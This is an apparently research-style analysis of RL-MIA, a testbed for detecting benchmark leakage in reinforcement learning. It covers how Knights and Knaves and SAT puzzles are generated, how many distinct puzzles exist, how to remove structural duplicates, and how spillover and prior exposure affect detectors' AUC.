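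One reason is the amount of exposure. According to the appendix, each injected puzzle occurs three times, but the stated training set size of 950 + 50 counts each only once. "Three times" could therefore mean three copies of each injected puzzle or three passes through the whole training set. With three copies, the model would see each injected puzzle three times as often as an ordinary training puzzle, which should make the injected ones easier to detect. Three passes would expose the model to both kinds equally often.

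The two accounts also describe different tests. RL-MIA imitates benchmark contamination if the leaked items are injected test puzzles, but it measures membership inference in general if they are ordinary training puzzles.

On either account, the puzzle split is closer to a newly written twin than to random injection, because the leaked puzzles come from an existing dataset and a program generated the clean ones separately. The two groups match only if the program used the same settings for both, such as the number of people in a K&K puzzle. A blind baseline could check this, as could running the detectors on the original model, before any reinforcement learning. The detectors' AUC on that model should be about 0.5, and a clearly higher or lower figure would mean that the groups differed from the start.

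The greatest risk is to people who reuse the testbed. Someone who has read only the main text might assume the 50 test puzzles are clean, since test sets normally are. If those puzzles were in the training data, the evaluation would compare leaked items with leaked items, and even a perfect detector would score about 0.5.

Zhang, Yue and colleagues built on these splits by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct again on K&K and SAT. Their paper gives both descriptions of the leaked items: the training portions in the main text and 50 injected test puzzles in the appendix. In their runs, Self-Critique did little better than chance, and worse than in the original experiments. One possible reason is a different choice of leaked puzzles. Another is that they cut the models' answers off at 1,024 tokens when they ran the detectors.

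Gwak and colleagues instead use the K&K and SAT puzzles to check that their detector isn't just telling sources apart, since the leaked and clean items in their main experiment come from different sources. They describe training as the only intended difference between the leaked and clean puzzles, so the check depends on how well the two groups match in other respects. Their training set includes 970 mathematics problems from RL-MIA that a summary table lists as non-members, although the model trains on all of them. Anyone who took labels from that table would get these problems wrong, but the paper's scores are unaffected because the detector doesn't have to classify them.

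RL-MIA's public data and training scripts are a better source for the labels than either description in the paper. Before using the testbed, researchers should search the training file for every puzzle in the detection task. The file should contain all of the leaked puzzles and none of the clean ones, and counting the copies of each leaked puzzle would clarify what "three times" means.

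## How are the logic puzzles generated, and how many different ones exist?

Searching a training file for a puzzle's exact text finds only word-for-word copies. It misses structural duplicates, which are puzzles that become identical once the people or variables are relabelled. How often these occur by chance depends on how many different puzzles the generator can produce, and that number is surprisingly low with small settings.

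### Knights and Knaves

In a Knights and Knaves puzzle, the truth-tellers are knights and the liars are knaves, and each person makes one statement.

Suppose A says "B is a knave" and B says "we are both knights". If A were a knave, A's statement would be false, so B would be a knight. B's statement would then be true, which would make A a knight, a contradiction. So A is a knight, A's statement is true, and B is a knave. This is consistent, since B's statement is false.

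The general rule is that each person's role must equal the truth of their statement. Let rᵢ be true if person i is a knight, and let Sᵢ be that person's statement. A solution is a choice of roles that makes this formula true:

(r₁ ⇔ S₁) ∧ (r₂ ⇔ S₂) ∧ … ∧ (r_N ⇔ S_N)

The sign ⇔ means that both sides are true or both are false, and ∧ means "and". Two people can have four combinations of roles, and only one of them works here:

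| A | B | A's statement | B's statement | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Knight | False | True | No, A would be a lying knight |
| Knight | Knave | True | False | Yes |
| Knave | Knight | False | False | No, B would be a lying knight |
| Knave | Knave | True | False | No, A would be a truthful knave |

RL-MIA takes its Knights and Knaves puzzles from *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which uses a program to generate them. The user sets the number of people and the maximum width and depth of their statements, and the program draws a random statement for each person. The simplest statements claim that someone is lying or telling the truth. Others are built from such claims with "not", "and", "or", "if … then" or "if and only if". Width limits how many parts a statement can join, and depth limits how far the parts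 can nest. Both limits are 2 in the released puzzles, and the printed examples join at most two simple claims, as in "Aurora is a knave and Isabella is a knight".

The program replaces statements that are impossible, such as a person claiming to be a knave, and some that are pointless, such as the same claim joined to itself by "and". A few odd ones still get through, as in a five-person example where Isabella says that Alexander is a knight if and only if Alexander is a knave. That can't be true, so Isabella is a knave. The other roles then follow one after another, and all five people are knaves. The number of people is therefore only a rough guide to how hard a puzzle is.

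A solver next tries every combination of roles, which for eight people means 2⁸ = 256. The program keeps a puzzle only if exactly one combination works. In a sample of 100,000 random eight-person puzzles, about 30% passed. The program can also write out a solution step by step, assuming a role for one person, looking for a contradiction and backtracking if it finds one.

Finally, the program turns the puzzle into English. It picks common first names at random and reports each statement with one of 18 templates, such as "According to Isabella, …" or "Zoey expressed that …".

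It can also alter an existing puzzle in six ways, which Xie, Huang and colleagues used to test whether models had memorised their training puzzles:

| Alteration | What the program does | Who tells the truth? |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | Gives one person a new random statement | Changes |
| Leaf | Replaces one simple claim inside a statement | Changes |
| Uncommon names | Uses names such as Zephyr or Elowen | Stays the same |
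| Other role names | Uses pairs such as saints and sinners | Stays the same |
| Reordering | Presents the statements in a different order | Stays the same |
| Flipped roles | Makes knights the liars and knaves the truth-tellers | Stays the same |

Altering a statement or a leaf creates a new puzzle with a different answer. The program makes up to 2,000 attempts to find one with a unique solution. When altering a leaf, it succeeded for only 76% of the two-person training puzzles, but for all those with seven or eight people. The four wording changes don't affect the logic, so each produces a structural duplicate. A researcher who used them to make clean items from training puzzles would be testing detectors on reworded copies.

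### SAT

Any Knights and Knaves puzzle can be rewritten as a SAT problem. A SAT formula consists of clauses, and each clause is a list of variables joined by "or", some of them negated. A satisfying assignment is a choice of true or false for each variable that makes every clause true. With A and B standing for "A is a knight" and "B is a knight", the two-person puzzle becomes:

(A ∨ B) ∧ (¬A ∨ ¬B) ∧ (A ∨ ¬B)

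Here ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". A's statement gives the clauses (A ∨ B) and (¬A ∨ ¬B), which together require exactly one of A and B to be a knight. B's statement gives the clause (A ∨ ¬B), since B can be a knight only if A is one too. Only setting A to true and B to false satisfies all three clauses.

The SAT puzzles in RL-MIA follow Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SATURN*, a method for training models on SAT problems of increasing difficulty. Three numbers describe a puzzle: n is the number of variables in each clause, k is the total number of variables, and l is the number of clauses. The program builds a puzzle in three steps:

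1. It chooses a hidden solution, a value of true or false for each of the k variables.
2. It collects clauses of n variables that the hidden solution satisfies.
3. It picks l clauses from this collection.

The hidden solution satisfies every clause that the program can pick, so every puzzle has at least one solution. (Anyone who rebuilds the program should follow the description in the paper's text. The printed pseudocode gives values only to the variables chosen for a clause, and not to all k.)

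A SAT puzzle can have many solutions, unlike the released Knights and Knaves puzzles. Liu and colleagues' prompt includes a worked example with four variables and three clauses, written as !B!C!D & A!B!D & AB!D. The exclamation mark means "not", and letters written together are joined by "or". The example gives the answer 1101 (A, B and D are true and C is false), but 11 of the 16 possible assignments satisfy the formula, and the automatic check accepts any of those 11.

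### The difficulty formula

Liu and colleagues estimate how hard a SAT puzzle is for a language model with this formula:

D = log₂(k) + 2 log₂(l) − n + k/n

More variables and more clauses raise D. Longer clauses lower it, because a clause with more variables is easier to satisfy. For n = 3, k = 5 and l = 5, the starting level for their 1.5-billion-parameter model, the terms are:

D = 2.32 + 4.64 − 3 + 1.67 = 5.63

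With 13 clauses instead of 5, the starting level for their 7-billion-parameter model, D rises to 8.39.

The formula is a rule of thumb. Its derivation adds a term for how rare solutions are to one for how entangled the variables are, but the theory of SAT does not require that sum. Liu and colleagues checked the formula against the share of puzzles that a model solved at least once in three attempts. A straight line in D accounted for 71% and 72% of the variation between settings for the two models they started from. After SAT training, it accounted for 75% for the smaller model and 50% for the larger one. A simpler formula did better on both small models (88% and 89%) but much worse on the large ones (45% and 16%). D's main advantage is that it works moderately well on all four models.

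Two settings with nearly the same D can still differ a lot in difficulty. Puzzles with (n, k, l) = (3, 5, 25) and (3, 6, 20) have D values of 10.3 and 10.2, but the 7-billion-parameter starting model solved 31% of the first and 53% of the second within three attempts. Leaked and clean puzzles should therefore share the same n, k and l, because matching them on D alone isn't enough to make the two groups alike.

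D is more useful for choosing a level at which the model solves some puzzles and fails others, since GRPO makes no update on an item whose answers are all right or all wrong. Liu and colleagues consider Knights and Knaves puzzles harder to tune because the usual control is the number of people. The generator's width and depth settings also give some control, but nobody has published a difficulty formula for them comparable to D.

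### Counting Knights and Knaves puzzles

Xie, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned models on 1,000 puzzles for each size from three to eight people, but on only 200 two-person puzzles, because so few combinations exist. They estimate that there are about 10²⁴ different eight-person puzzles. Their released dataset, *knights-and-knaves* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2024), has training sets of the same sizes, plus 100 test puzzles for each number of people.

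It is easy to check this estimate. With N people there are 2N simple claims, because each person can be called a knight or a knave. If a statement is a simple claim, the negation of one, or two claims joined by one of the four other connectives, then each person has

2N + 2N + 4 × (2N)²

possible statements. For eight people this is 1,056, and 1,056⁸ is about 1.5 × 10²⁴, in line with the published figure.

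However, this count includes the same puzzle many times over. "Noah is a knight and Lily is a knave" means the same as "Lily is a knave and Noah is a knight", and "Noah is not a knave" means the same as "Noah is a knight". The people can also swap names. A stricter count treats two puzzles as the same if, after some renaming of the people, every statement is true in exactly the same cases. This merges all structural duplicates, as well as puzzles that differ only in how they express a statement:

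| People | Puzzles as written | Logically different puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,184 | 136 |
| 3 | 3.8 million | 9,348 |
| 4 | 5.5 billion | 1 million |
| 5 | 1.3 × 10¹³ | 150 million |
| 8 | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10¹⁵ |

These figures include puzzles without a unique solution, so the number of usable puzzles is lower. Only 57 logically different two-person puzzles have a unique solution. The 200 two-person training puzzles must therefore include many logical duplicates, and most of the 100 two-person test puzzles probably match at least one training puzzle logically, even if no two puzzles have the same text.

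Three people are also too few to avoid matches. If all 9,348 puzzles were equally likely, about 5 of 50 new ones would match one of 1,000 training puzzles. The real number should be a good deal higher, because many of the 9,348 have no unique solution and because the generator favours simple statements. It first picks a type of statement, with each type equally likely, so each of the few simple claims comes up far more often than any particular combination of two claims. With eight people, there are so many possible puzzles that a match is extremely unlikely even with this bias.

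But a testbed can't always use eight-person puzzles. Apart from OpenAI's o1, the best models that Xie, Huang and colleagues tested in late 2024 solved at most 70% of two-person puzzles and 11% of eight-person ones. The small models in RL-MIA may rarely solve an eight-person puzzle, in which case training on one would leave little trace. Five-person puzzles look like a reasonable compromise if the model can solve some of them, because matches should already be rare at that size.

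### Counting SAT puzzles

For the smallest SATURN setting, with n = 3, k = 5 and l = 5, the count is exact. There are 10 ways to choose three variables out of five, and each of the three can be negated or not:

possible clauses = C(5, 3) × 2³ = 10 × 8 = 80

possible formulas = C(80, 5) = 24,040,016

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. All of these formulas have a solution, because each three-variable clause rules out 4 of the 32 possible assignments and five clauses can rule out at most 20.

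The count assumes that no variable occurs twice in a clause and no clause occurs twice in a formula. The paper's formal definition of an (n, k, l) puzzle would allow both kinds of repetition. However, the constructor chooses n of the k variables for each clause, then picks l clauses from a collection and removes duplicates. This implies that neither repetition occurs, although the paper doesn't say so outright. In a ten-clause puzzle printed in the paper, each clause has three different variables and no clause is repeated, which is consistent with this reading.

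Many of the 24 million formulas are versions of each other. There are 5! = 120 ways to swap the names of the five variables and 2⁵ = 32 ways to choose which variables to negate throughout the formula. Negating a variable only swaps true and false for that variable in the solution. A single formula can therefore have up to 120 × 32 = 3,840 versions, so the number of structurally different puzzles could be as low as 6,261.

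RL-MIA trains on 500 SAT puzzles and uses 50 clean ones. If all formulas at this setting were equally likely, the expected number of clean puzzles with a structural duplicate in the training set would be at most

50 × 500 × 3,840 / 24,040,016 ≈ 4

The limit is not quite exact for puzzles from the SATURN program, which builds each puzzle around a hidden solution and so favours formulas with many solutions, although Liu and colleagues describe its sampling as uniform. At this setting a formula has between 12 and 24 solutions, and one with 24 is twice as likely to come up as one with 12. Allowing for this raises the limit from 4 to just under 6. If two formulas count as duplicates when renaming variables makes them match, but not when negating variables is also needed, the expected number falls to roughly 0.1.

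With 13 clauses, duplicates almost disappear. There are C(80, 13), or about 3 × 10¹⁴, formulas. The program never produces the ones with no solution, but at least 4.7 × 10¹³ remain, because that many fit any one hidden solution. The expected number of duplicates among 50 clean puzzles is less than 0.00001. Adding eight clauses is an easy way to get clean items that differ from the training items, as long as the model can still solve some of the puzzles.

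### The sizes in RL-MIA

Tao and colleagues report how many puzzles they used, but not how many people are in each Knights and Knaves puzzle or which values of n, k and l they chose for SAT. Depending on these values, several clean puzzles could be relabelled copies of training puzzles, or almost certainly none would be.

RL-MIA uses 950 Knights and Knaves puzzles from the training set. They can't all be two-person puzzles from the released dataset, which has only 200 of those for training. They could all have the same number of people, from three to eight, or be a mixture. For SAT, the setting with 13 clauses would be a natural choice, because SATURN starts its 7-billion-parameter model there, most of RL-MIA's models are about that size, and the two papers share several authors. This is a guess, but anyone could check it by counting the people, variables and clauses in RL-MIA's public data.

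### Removing structural duplicates

An exact text match misses structural duplicates because a generator can express one puzzle in a huge number of ways. With 18 templates, an eight-person puzzle has 18⁸, or about 11 billion, possible wordings before any name changes. The two-person puzzle about A and B could appear in a training file as

*You meet Jack and Sophia. Jack said, "Sophia is a knave." Sophia remarked, "Jack is a knight and Sophia is a knight."*

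and among the clean items as

*You meet Theron and Zora. "Theron is a sage and Zora is a sage," claimed Theron. According to Zora, "Theron is a fool."*

Zora has replaced A, Theron has replaced B, and sages and fools have replaced knights and knaves. A looser text match, which looks for shared phrases, instead makes unrelated puzzles look alike, because every puzzle begins with nearly the same sentences about an island and its inhabitants.

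SAT puzzles have no such wording, but their letters can still change. Swapping A and E turns the formula !ADE & ABC into AD!E & BCE, which is the same problem with different text in both clauses.

The solution is to give every puzzle a standard form and compare those forms. For Knights and Knaves, it takes four steps:

1. Record each person's statement in symbols, without names or wording.
2. Replace each statement with a list of the role combinations that make it true.
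3. Write out the puzzle with the people numbered in every possible order, and keep the version that comes first alphabetically.
4. Discard any puzzle whose standard form has already occurred.

Some datasets already store each puzzle's statements as symbols, including *training knight knave 9*, a public collection of nine-person puzzles about truthful pioneers and lying laggards. But comparing the stored lists directly would treat equivalent statements as different if they were recorded differently. In one puzzle, Samuel says that Matthew is a pioneer, and the list records this as "not lying". The same claim could be stored in another puzzle as "telling the truth". Listing the role combinations that make each statement true avoids this problem.

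For SAT, the program tries every renaming and negation of the variables, sorts the letters within each clause and the clauses within each formula, and again keeps the version that comes first. A five-variable puzzle has 3,840 versions to try, and the people in an eight-person Knights and Knaves puzzle can be numbered in 40,320 orders. A computer can try them all quickly for a few thousand puzzles of either kind.

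If researchers remove duplicates only from the clean group, they discard mostly simple puzzles, which are the most likely to match something in the training set. The clean group then becomes slightly more complicated than the leaked group, and a blind baseline could detect the difference. Duan and colleagues warned of a similar effect when they removed clean texts that overlapped with the Pile. It is safer to generate a single pool of puzzles, remove every duplicate within it and every match with the other training puzzles, and only then choose at random which puzzles to inject. This is impossible with two-person puzzles at RL-MIA's scale, because the test needs 100 different puzzles and only 57 exist.

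## What does a newly generated puzzle rule out, and what does it leave open?

Removing duplicates makes sure that the clean puzzles differ from those in the testbed's own training set, but it doesn't show what the model had read before that. For this, researchers rely on the puzzles being new, as Tao and colleagues do in RL-MIA. Spelled out, their argument has four steps:

1. A program generated the puzzle after the developers had collected the model's earlier training data.
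2. So many puzzles are possible that the same one is very unlikely to have existed already.
3. The model therefore didn't see the puzzle before reinforcement learning.
4. Any sign that the model trained on the puzzle must therefore come from reinforcement learning.

With some precautions, the first two steps usually hold. The third is true only in a narrow sense, and the fourth does not follow from the first three alone.

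### Is the puzzle really new?

The models in RL-MIA were all released before the Knights and Knaves and SATURN datasets. The newest, the Qwen2.5 family, came out in September 2024, while Knights and Knaves appeared in October 2024 and SATURN in May 2025. *Logic-RL* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2025) also describes Knights and Knaves puzzles as unseen data for its starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, but that model came out in January 2025, three months after the dataset. The dates alone therefore don't prove that the puzzles were unseen, though they probably were, since the model solved only 1% of eight-person puzzles before the Logic-RL training.

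A recent date also doesn't guarantee that a puzzle is new. The Knights and Knaves generator works from a random seed, a number that fixes all of its random choices, so running the same program with the same seed and settings produces the same puzzles. A researcher who reuses a published seed could therefore generate puzzles that have been public for years. Researchers can avoid this by picking an unusual seed and comparing the results with the published dataset.

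The chance that a newly generated puzzle has already appeared in a model's training data depends on how many puzzles are possible and how many the model has trained on. *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026) describes training on 300,000 generated Knights and Knaves puzzles. If a model had trained on that many four-person puzzles, about a quarter of newly generated ones would match one of them, because only about a million logically different ones exist. With five people, the share would fall to 0.2%. The true shares are higher because the generator favours simple statements.

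Some other puzzles have far fewer possible instances. In the Game of 24, the solver has to reach 24 from four numbers between 1 and 13. The same paper counts only 1,345 solvable sets of numbers and uses 1,076 of them for training. A solvable set drawn at random, however recently, would therefore be in the training data four times out of five. To avoid this, the paper keeps the other 269 sets out of training in every possible order.

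### Three kinds of prior exposure

Suppose that these checks succeed and the puzzle is new. The model may still have met something very like it:

| Earlier contact with | Example | Does a new puzzle rule it out? |
|---|---|---|
| The item | The same puzzle, perhaps with different names | Yes, if enough puzzles are possible |
| The dataset and its templates | Other puzzles from the 2024 dataset, in the same wording | No |
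| The type of puzzle | Knights and Knaves puzzles in books and on websites | No |

Xie, Huang and colleagues trace this type of puzzle to Raymond Smullyan's *What Is the Name of This Book?*, published in 1978, so a model trained on web text has very likely read similar puzzles along with their solutions. Before Xie, Gao and colleagues trained it, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M solved 49% of two-person puzzles and 40% of three-person ones, while guessing would give 25% and 12.5%. The model clearly had some relevant ability before this training, though part of it may be general reasoning rather than familiarity with this type of puzzle.

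A model may also have seen the wording of this particular dataset. Its puzzles begin with the sentence "A very special island is inhabited only by knights and knaves", which *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) still quotes two years later. The generator can also produce worked solutions with fixed phrases such as "No contradiction is found in their claim". A model trained on these solutions may repeat the phrases for every Knights and Knaves puzzle, leaked or clean. CDD, which detects near-identical answers, could then flag both groups, even though none of the puzzles had appeared in the model's earlier training.

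Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboards*, make the same point about evaluation data in general. They keep private and synthetic test sets for comparing models, but warn that these sets aren't guaranteed to be uncontaminated.

### Logic puzzles as training material

Since 2025, models have become much more likely to have seen a puzzle's type in training, because logic puzzles suit RLVR well. A program can generate as many as needed, adjust their difficulty and check the answers. In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M on fewer than 5,000 Knights and Knaves puzzles with three to seven people. Its average accuracy on puzzles with two to eight people rose from 19% to 89%. Liu and colleagues built SATURN for the same purpose and released 1,500 training puzzles and the program that makes them.

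Other collections cover a wider range of tasks. *SynLogic* (2025), from the Chinese AI company MiniMax, contains 35 kinds of logic task, and its creators trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on them. *Scaling the Scaling Logic* (2026) describes training on nearly a thousand task families.

Knights and Knaves puzzles are also now a standard test for new training methods. *Sharpness-Guided Group Relative Policy Optimization via Probability Shaping* (Le, Ngo Van and colleagues, 2025) uses them to test a variant of GRPO, and *Shrinking the Variance* (2025) uses two sets of at least 10,000 puzzles each. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) uses a training set of only 300 puzzles, drawn from the public dataset. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* uses 1,000 puzzles for each number of people from three to seven.

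Most of these are research models, so they don't prove that any particular commercial model has trained on Knights and Knaves puzzles. But the reinforcement learning data for Olmo 3, a widely used open model, contained about half of ZebraLogic, a logic puzzle benchmark. Researchers should assume that a model from 2025 or later has trained on similar puzzles unless the developer's data show otherwise.

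RL-MIA's leaked Knights and Knaves puzzles come from a dataset that has been public since October 2024, while its clean ones are new. A newer model may therefore have been trained on the leaked puzzles before the experiment began, but can't have been trained on the clean ones. A detector that picks up this earlier training would get an AUC above 0.5, and the researchers would credit it with detecting exposure during reinforcement learning. Generating the leaked and clean puzzles together in one new pool solves this problem.

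The puzzles may also be too easy for newer models. GRPO makes no update when all eight answers to a question are correct, which happens with probability p⁸ if the model solves the puzzle with probability p on each attempt. Xie, Gao and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3-mini, at its high reasoning setting, solved 95% of five-person puzzles in early 2025. Since 0.95⁸ is about 0.66, a model of that ability would learn nothing from about two thirds of the leaked puzzles. The share would be larger if the puzzles varied in difficulty, because the model would solve the easy ones almost every time.

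Larger puzzles are an obvious remedy, but published accuracies are a poor guide to the right size. Xie, Huang and colleagues report that OpenAI's o1 solved 86% of eight-person puzzles, while Xie, Gao and colleagues report 20% for a December 2024 version of o1. Differences in the prompt, required answer format or model version could explain the gap. Researchers need to measure their own model's accuracy with their own prompt before choosing a puzzle size.

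### Does a signal point to the stage or to the puzzle?

Suppose all the puzzles are new and a random draw decides which ones to inject. Prior exposure to the dataset and to the puzzle type is then the same, on average, for the injected puzzles and the rest. If a detector scores the injected puzzles higher by more than chance would explain, the cause must be the reinforcement learning.

The random draw justifies attributing any signal to the reinforcement learning (RL) stage, and it would do so for old benchmark items too. Without it, even two groups of new puzzles could differ in difficulty or wording, so the attribution would fail. Using new puzzles also means that the model hasn't memorised either group before RL starts. This helps because old memories can hide the effect of RL, as they may do on AIME 2024, but it is a smaller benefit than being able to attribute any signal to the RL stage.

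Reinforcement learning (RL) can also produce a signal on a puzzle the model never trained on. RL tends to narrow a model's answers until it settles on one way of reasoning, which Tao and colleagues call policy collapse. They first tried to detect leaks from token entropy, which falls as answers narrow, but found it unreliable because policy collapse also occurs on clean items. Low entropy on a Knights and Knaves puzzle might come from training on that puzzle, or only from training on the many similar puzzles in RL-MIA's training set.

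### How much do models memorise, and how much do they learn?

Xie, Huang and colleagues designed their dataset to answer this question for supervised fine-tuning. They reasoned that a student who has memorised an answer can give it again but fails when the question changes slightly. Their memorisation score combines the two observations:

memorisation score = accuracy × (1 − consistency)

Accuracy is the share of puzzles the model solves. Consistency is the share of those solved puzzles that it still solves after a small change, such as a new statement for one person.

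Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 training puzzles, but only 30 of those 80 after the alteration. Accuracy is 0.8 and consistency is 30/80 = 0.375, so the score is 0.8 × (1 − 0.375) = 0.5. This means the model can solve half of the training puzzles only in their original form. A low score doesn't always mean that the model reasons well, because a model that solves just 5 of 100 puzzles can't score above 0.05. Accuracy therefore has to be reported alongside the score.

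They fine-tuned Llama3-8B and GPT4o-mini on puzzles of one size at a time. One version of the training data contained only questions and final answers, and the other also included worked solutions. On eight-person training puzzles, the memorisation score reached about 50%. Scores were higher for hard puzzles than for easy ones, and higher when the alteration changed the logic than when it changed only the names or the order of the statements.

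Flipping the roles was an exception. When knights became the liars, accuracy fell almost to zero and Llama3-8B's memorisation score rose to about 80%. Xie, Huang and colleagues suggest that the models associate knights with honesty and don't apply the altered rule. The result doesn't show whether the models learned that association in earlier training or from the fine-tuning puzzles, in which knights told the truth.

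The models were also learning to solve puzzles in general. As training went on, the memorisation score rose, but the share of solved puzzles that the models failed after an alteration fell. The score is accuracy multiplied by that share, so it could rise because accuracy was rising too. For example, if accuracy goes from 30% to 90% while the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score rises from 0.24 to 0.54.

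The clearest evidence comes from a larger experiment that trained GPT4o-mini on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with answers only. The model solved 52% of new eight-person puzzles, compared with about 1% before training and 0.4% for guessing. It also solved about 90% of four- and five-person puzzles, despite training on neither size. It must have learned a method from the training answers rather than recalled the answers to the new puzzles, because 10,000 puzzles are a tiny fraction of the eight-person puzzles that exist.

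Some gains appeared even when the training answers were wrong. For each puzzle, Xie, Huang and colleagues swapped the roles of a random number of people, at least one, in the answer. Llama3-8B improved on new puzzles after training only on such answers. They suggest that it learned from the people whose roles were still correct. This is a little surprising, since on average only two of the five roles in a five-person puzzle would be correct if every number of swaps was equally likely. Some of the improvement may have come from learning how to set out an answer. GPT4o-mini, the stronger model, didn't improve when every answer was wrong, and got worse at easier puzzles. It improved when at most half the answers were wrong.

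These results suggest a limit on how well detectors can score, even when every label is correct. Suppose a model memorises half of the leaked puzzles and solves the rest by a general method, so that its answers to the rest look just like its answers to clean puzzles. A detector that recognised every memorised puzzle would rank that half above all the clean puzzles but could only guess on the other half. Its AUC would be 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

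Xie, Huang and colleagues could partly predict which training puzzles a model had memorised and which it could still solve after an alteration. They trained classifiers to tell the two groups apart for three-person puzzles. Using text features such as word choice and length, the classifiers reached an AUC of 0.63 for GPT4o-mini trained on answers only and 0.79 for the version trained with worked solutions. Detectors may therefore find some sorts of leaked puzzle much more easily than others.

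### Spillover in reinforcement learning

All of those experiments used supervised fine-tuning. RLVR should produce less memorisation of that kind, because the model never sees a written solution. Xie, Gao and colleagues compared the two approaches and concluded that supervised fine-tuning relies heavily on memorisation, while reinforcement learning generalises.

Their results show that the general skill can extend to larger puzzles than those used in training. After their model trained on puzzles with at most seven people, its accuracy on eight-person puzzles rose from 1% to 67%. Liu and colleagues found something similar with SAT puzzles. Two rounds of training raised their 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 54% to 90% on new puzzles with three variables per clause, five variables and 13 clauses. On harder settings that it had never trained on, the share of puzzles it solved within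 three attempts rose from 36% to 64%.

RL-MIA probably produces less spillover than this, because each leaked puzzle occurs only three times in training, whereas *Logic-RL* made about six passes through its data (3,600 training steps of eight puzzles each). Tao and colleagues don't report the model's accuracy on the clean puzzles before and after training, which would show how large the spillover was.

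One way spillover makes leaked puzzles harder to detect is by raising the scores of clean puzzles. Imagine a detector that measures how alike a model's answers are, on a scale from 0 to 1. Before training, the average is 0.5 for all puzzles. If training raised only the leaked puzzles' average, to 0.8, the gap would be 0.3. But if training also makes the model's answers more alike on every puzzle of this type, the averages might be 0.85 for leaked puzzles and 0.75 for clean ones, a gap of only 0.1. With roughly bell-shaped scores and a standard deviation of 0.2 in each group, the AUC would fall from 0.86 to 0.64.

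A general skill can also stop the model from learning anything about a particular puzzle. Once the model solves a leaked puzzle in all eight attempts, GRPO has nothing left to reinforce. If all puzzles were equally difficult, a model with 54% accuracy would solve less than 1% of them in all eight attempts, while a model with 90% accuracy would do so for more than 40%. A model that learns the general method faster therefore gets fewer updates from each leaked puzzle.

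In the mathematics experiment by Zhang, Yue and colleagues, recurring fragments increased on problems outside the training data by about 69% as much as on problems in it. Most of the increase on the training problems would therefore have occurred without any leak of the problems themselves.

Researchers can measure spillover in a testbed by training a second model on the 950 ordinary puzzles without the 50 injected ones. If the detector's scores for those 50 puzzles are almost as high in the second model as in the first, the detector is mostly measuring the general effect of training on such puzzles. Researchers can also train two models and inject a different half of the pool into each, so that every puzzle is leaked for one model and clean for the other. This also cancels out differences in difficulty.

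### Training on the test set or on the training set

If reinforcement learning mostly teaches a general skill, a model that trains on similar problems should do about as well on a benchmark as one that trains on the benchmark itself. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, tested this with Qwen2.5 models. They used GRPO on either the official training set of a benchmark or its test set, and then compared the two models on the test set. The 7-billion-parameter models had these accuracies, in per cent:

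| Benchmark | Before training | After RL on the training set | After RL on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 68.80 | 74.04 | 74.00 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 88.40 | 91.72 | 91.87 |
| DeepScaler (mathematics) | 35.70 | 42.36 | 42.64 |
| HeadQA (healthcare questions) | 52.24 | 75.20 | 75.60 |

For the smaller, 3-billion-parameter models, the difference was also below one percentage point on every benchmark. In these experiments, direct access to the test questions gave almost no advantage over ordinary practice.

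Supervised fine-tuning gave a very different result. On MATH, the larger model scored 68.80% before fine-tuning, 42.00% after fine-tuning on the training set with worked solutions, and 64.20% after fine-tuning on the test set. Because the score fell in both cases, the gap between the two fine-tuned scores is less informative, and part of it may reflect how much damage each dataset did.

*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports an experiment closer to a testbed. It randomly splits MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, in half and trains models on one half with reinforcement learning, using the questions but not their correct answers. Accuracy on the two halves was almost the same across the models tested, so a detector that relied only on accuracy would not have identified the half used for training.

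The leak may still have left a trace. A model could solve 74% of the problems in both halves but give more uniform answers to those it had trained on, and detectors designed for RLVR test for that uniformity. But the results mean that a detector can't rely on a clear jump in accuracy like the one that appeared when Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on exact copies of MBPP items.

Averages can also hide differences between easy and hard problems. Chen and colleagues trained five models, each on one difficulty level of MATH, and tested every model on all five levels. The five had nearly the same average accuracy, but the model trained on the hardest problems did much better on them than the others did. On easy problems the gap was small. The training of that model covered both the hardest level and the exact problems tested, so we can't tell which helped. If training on the exact problems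 helped, leaked items would be easier to detect among hard puzzles than among easy ones. Xie, Huang and colleagues found higher memorisation scores for large puzzles, which is consistent with this.

### Has a detector that copes with spillover passed a harder test?

Spillover arguably makes the testbed more demanding, so a detector that succeeds there deserves more trust. A developer whose training data include GSM8K test questions has probably also trained on the GSM8K training set, so a useful detector must separate leaked items from very similar clean ones. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Self-Critique reached an AUC of 0.66 on Knights and Knaves puzzles. If the leaked and clean puzzles are otherwise matched, and the result isn't luck, the detector must be responding to something specific to individual puzzles, because the model's general skill applies to both groups.

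The reply works only for detectors that succeed. When a detector's AUC is close to 0.5, the detector may be poor, or training may have left nothing specific to the leaked puzzles for it to find. A version of the memorisation score could help to separate these explanations. Researchers would alter each leaked puzzle slightly and check whether the model does worse on the altered version. They would also need to test the clean puzzles this way, because a model that has only partly learned the method will fail on some altered puzzles whether or not it was trained on the originals. If performance drops equally in both groups, researchers can learn little about the detector from its low AUC.

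Spillover also causes a problem that the AUC doesn't measure, because the AUC depends only on how the puzzles rank within one model. Suppose an auditor uses the detector from the earlier example and flags every puzzle that scores above 0.7. If the model has never trained on such puzzles, clean ones score 0.5 on average with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the auditor flags 16% of them. If the model has practised the type, clean puzzles average 0.75 and the auditor flags 60%. The auditor would then accuse the developer of leaking puzzles that the model had never seen. To set a fair cut-off, the auditor needs clean items of the same type. A program can generate these for logic puzzles, but they rarely exist for a published benchmark.

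## How well do detectors perform on these testbeds?

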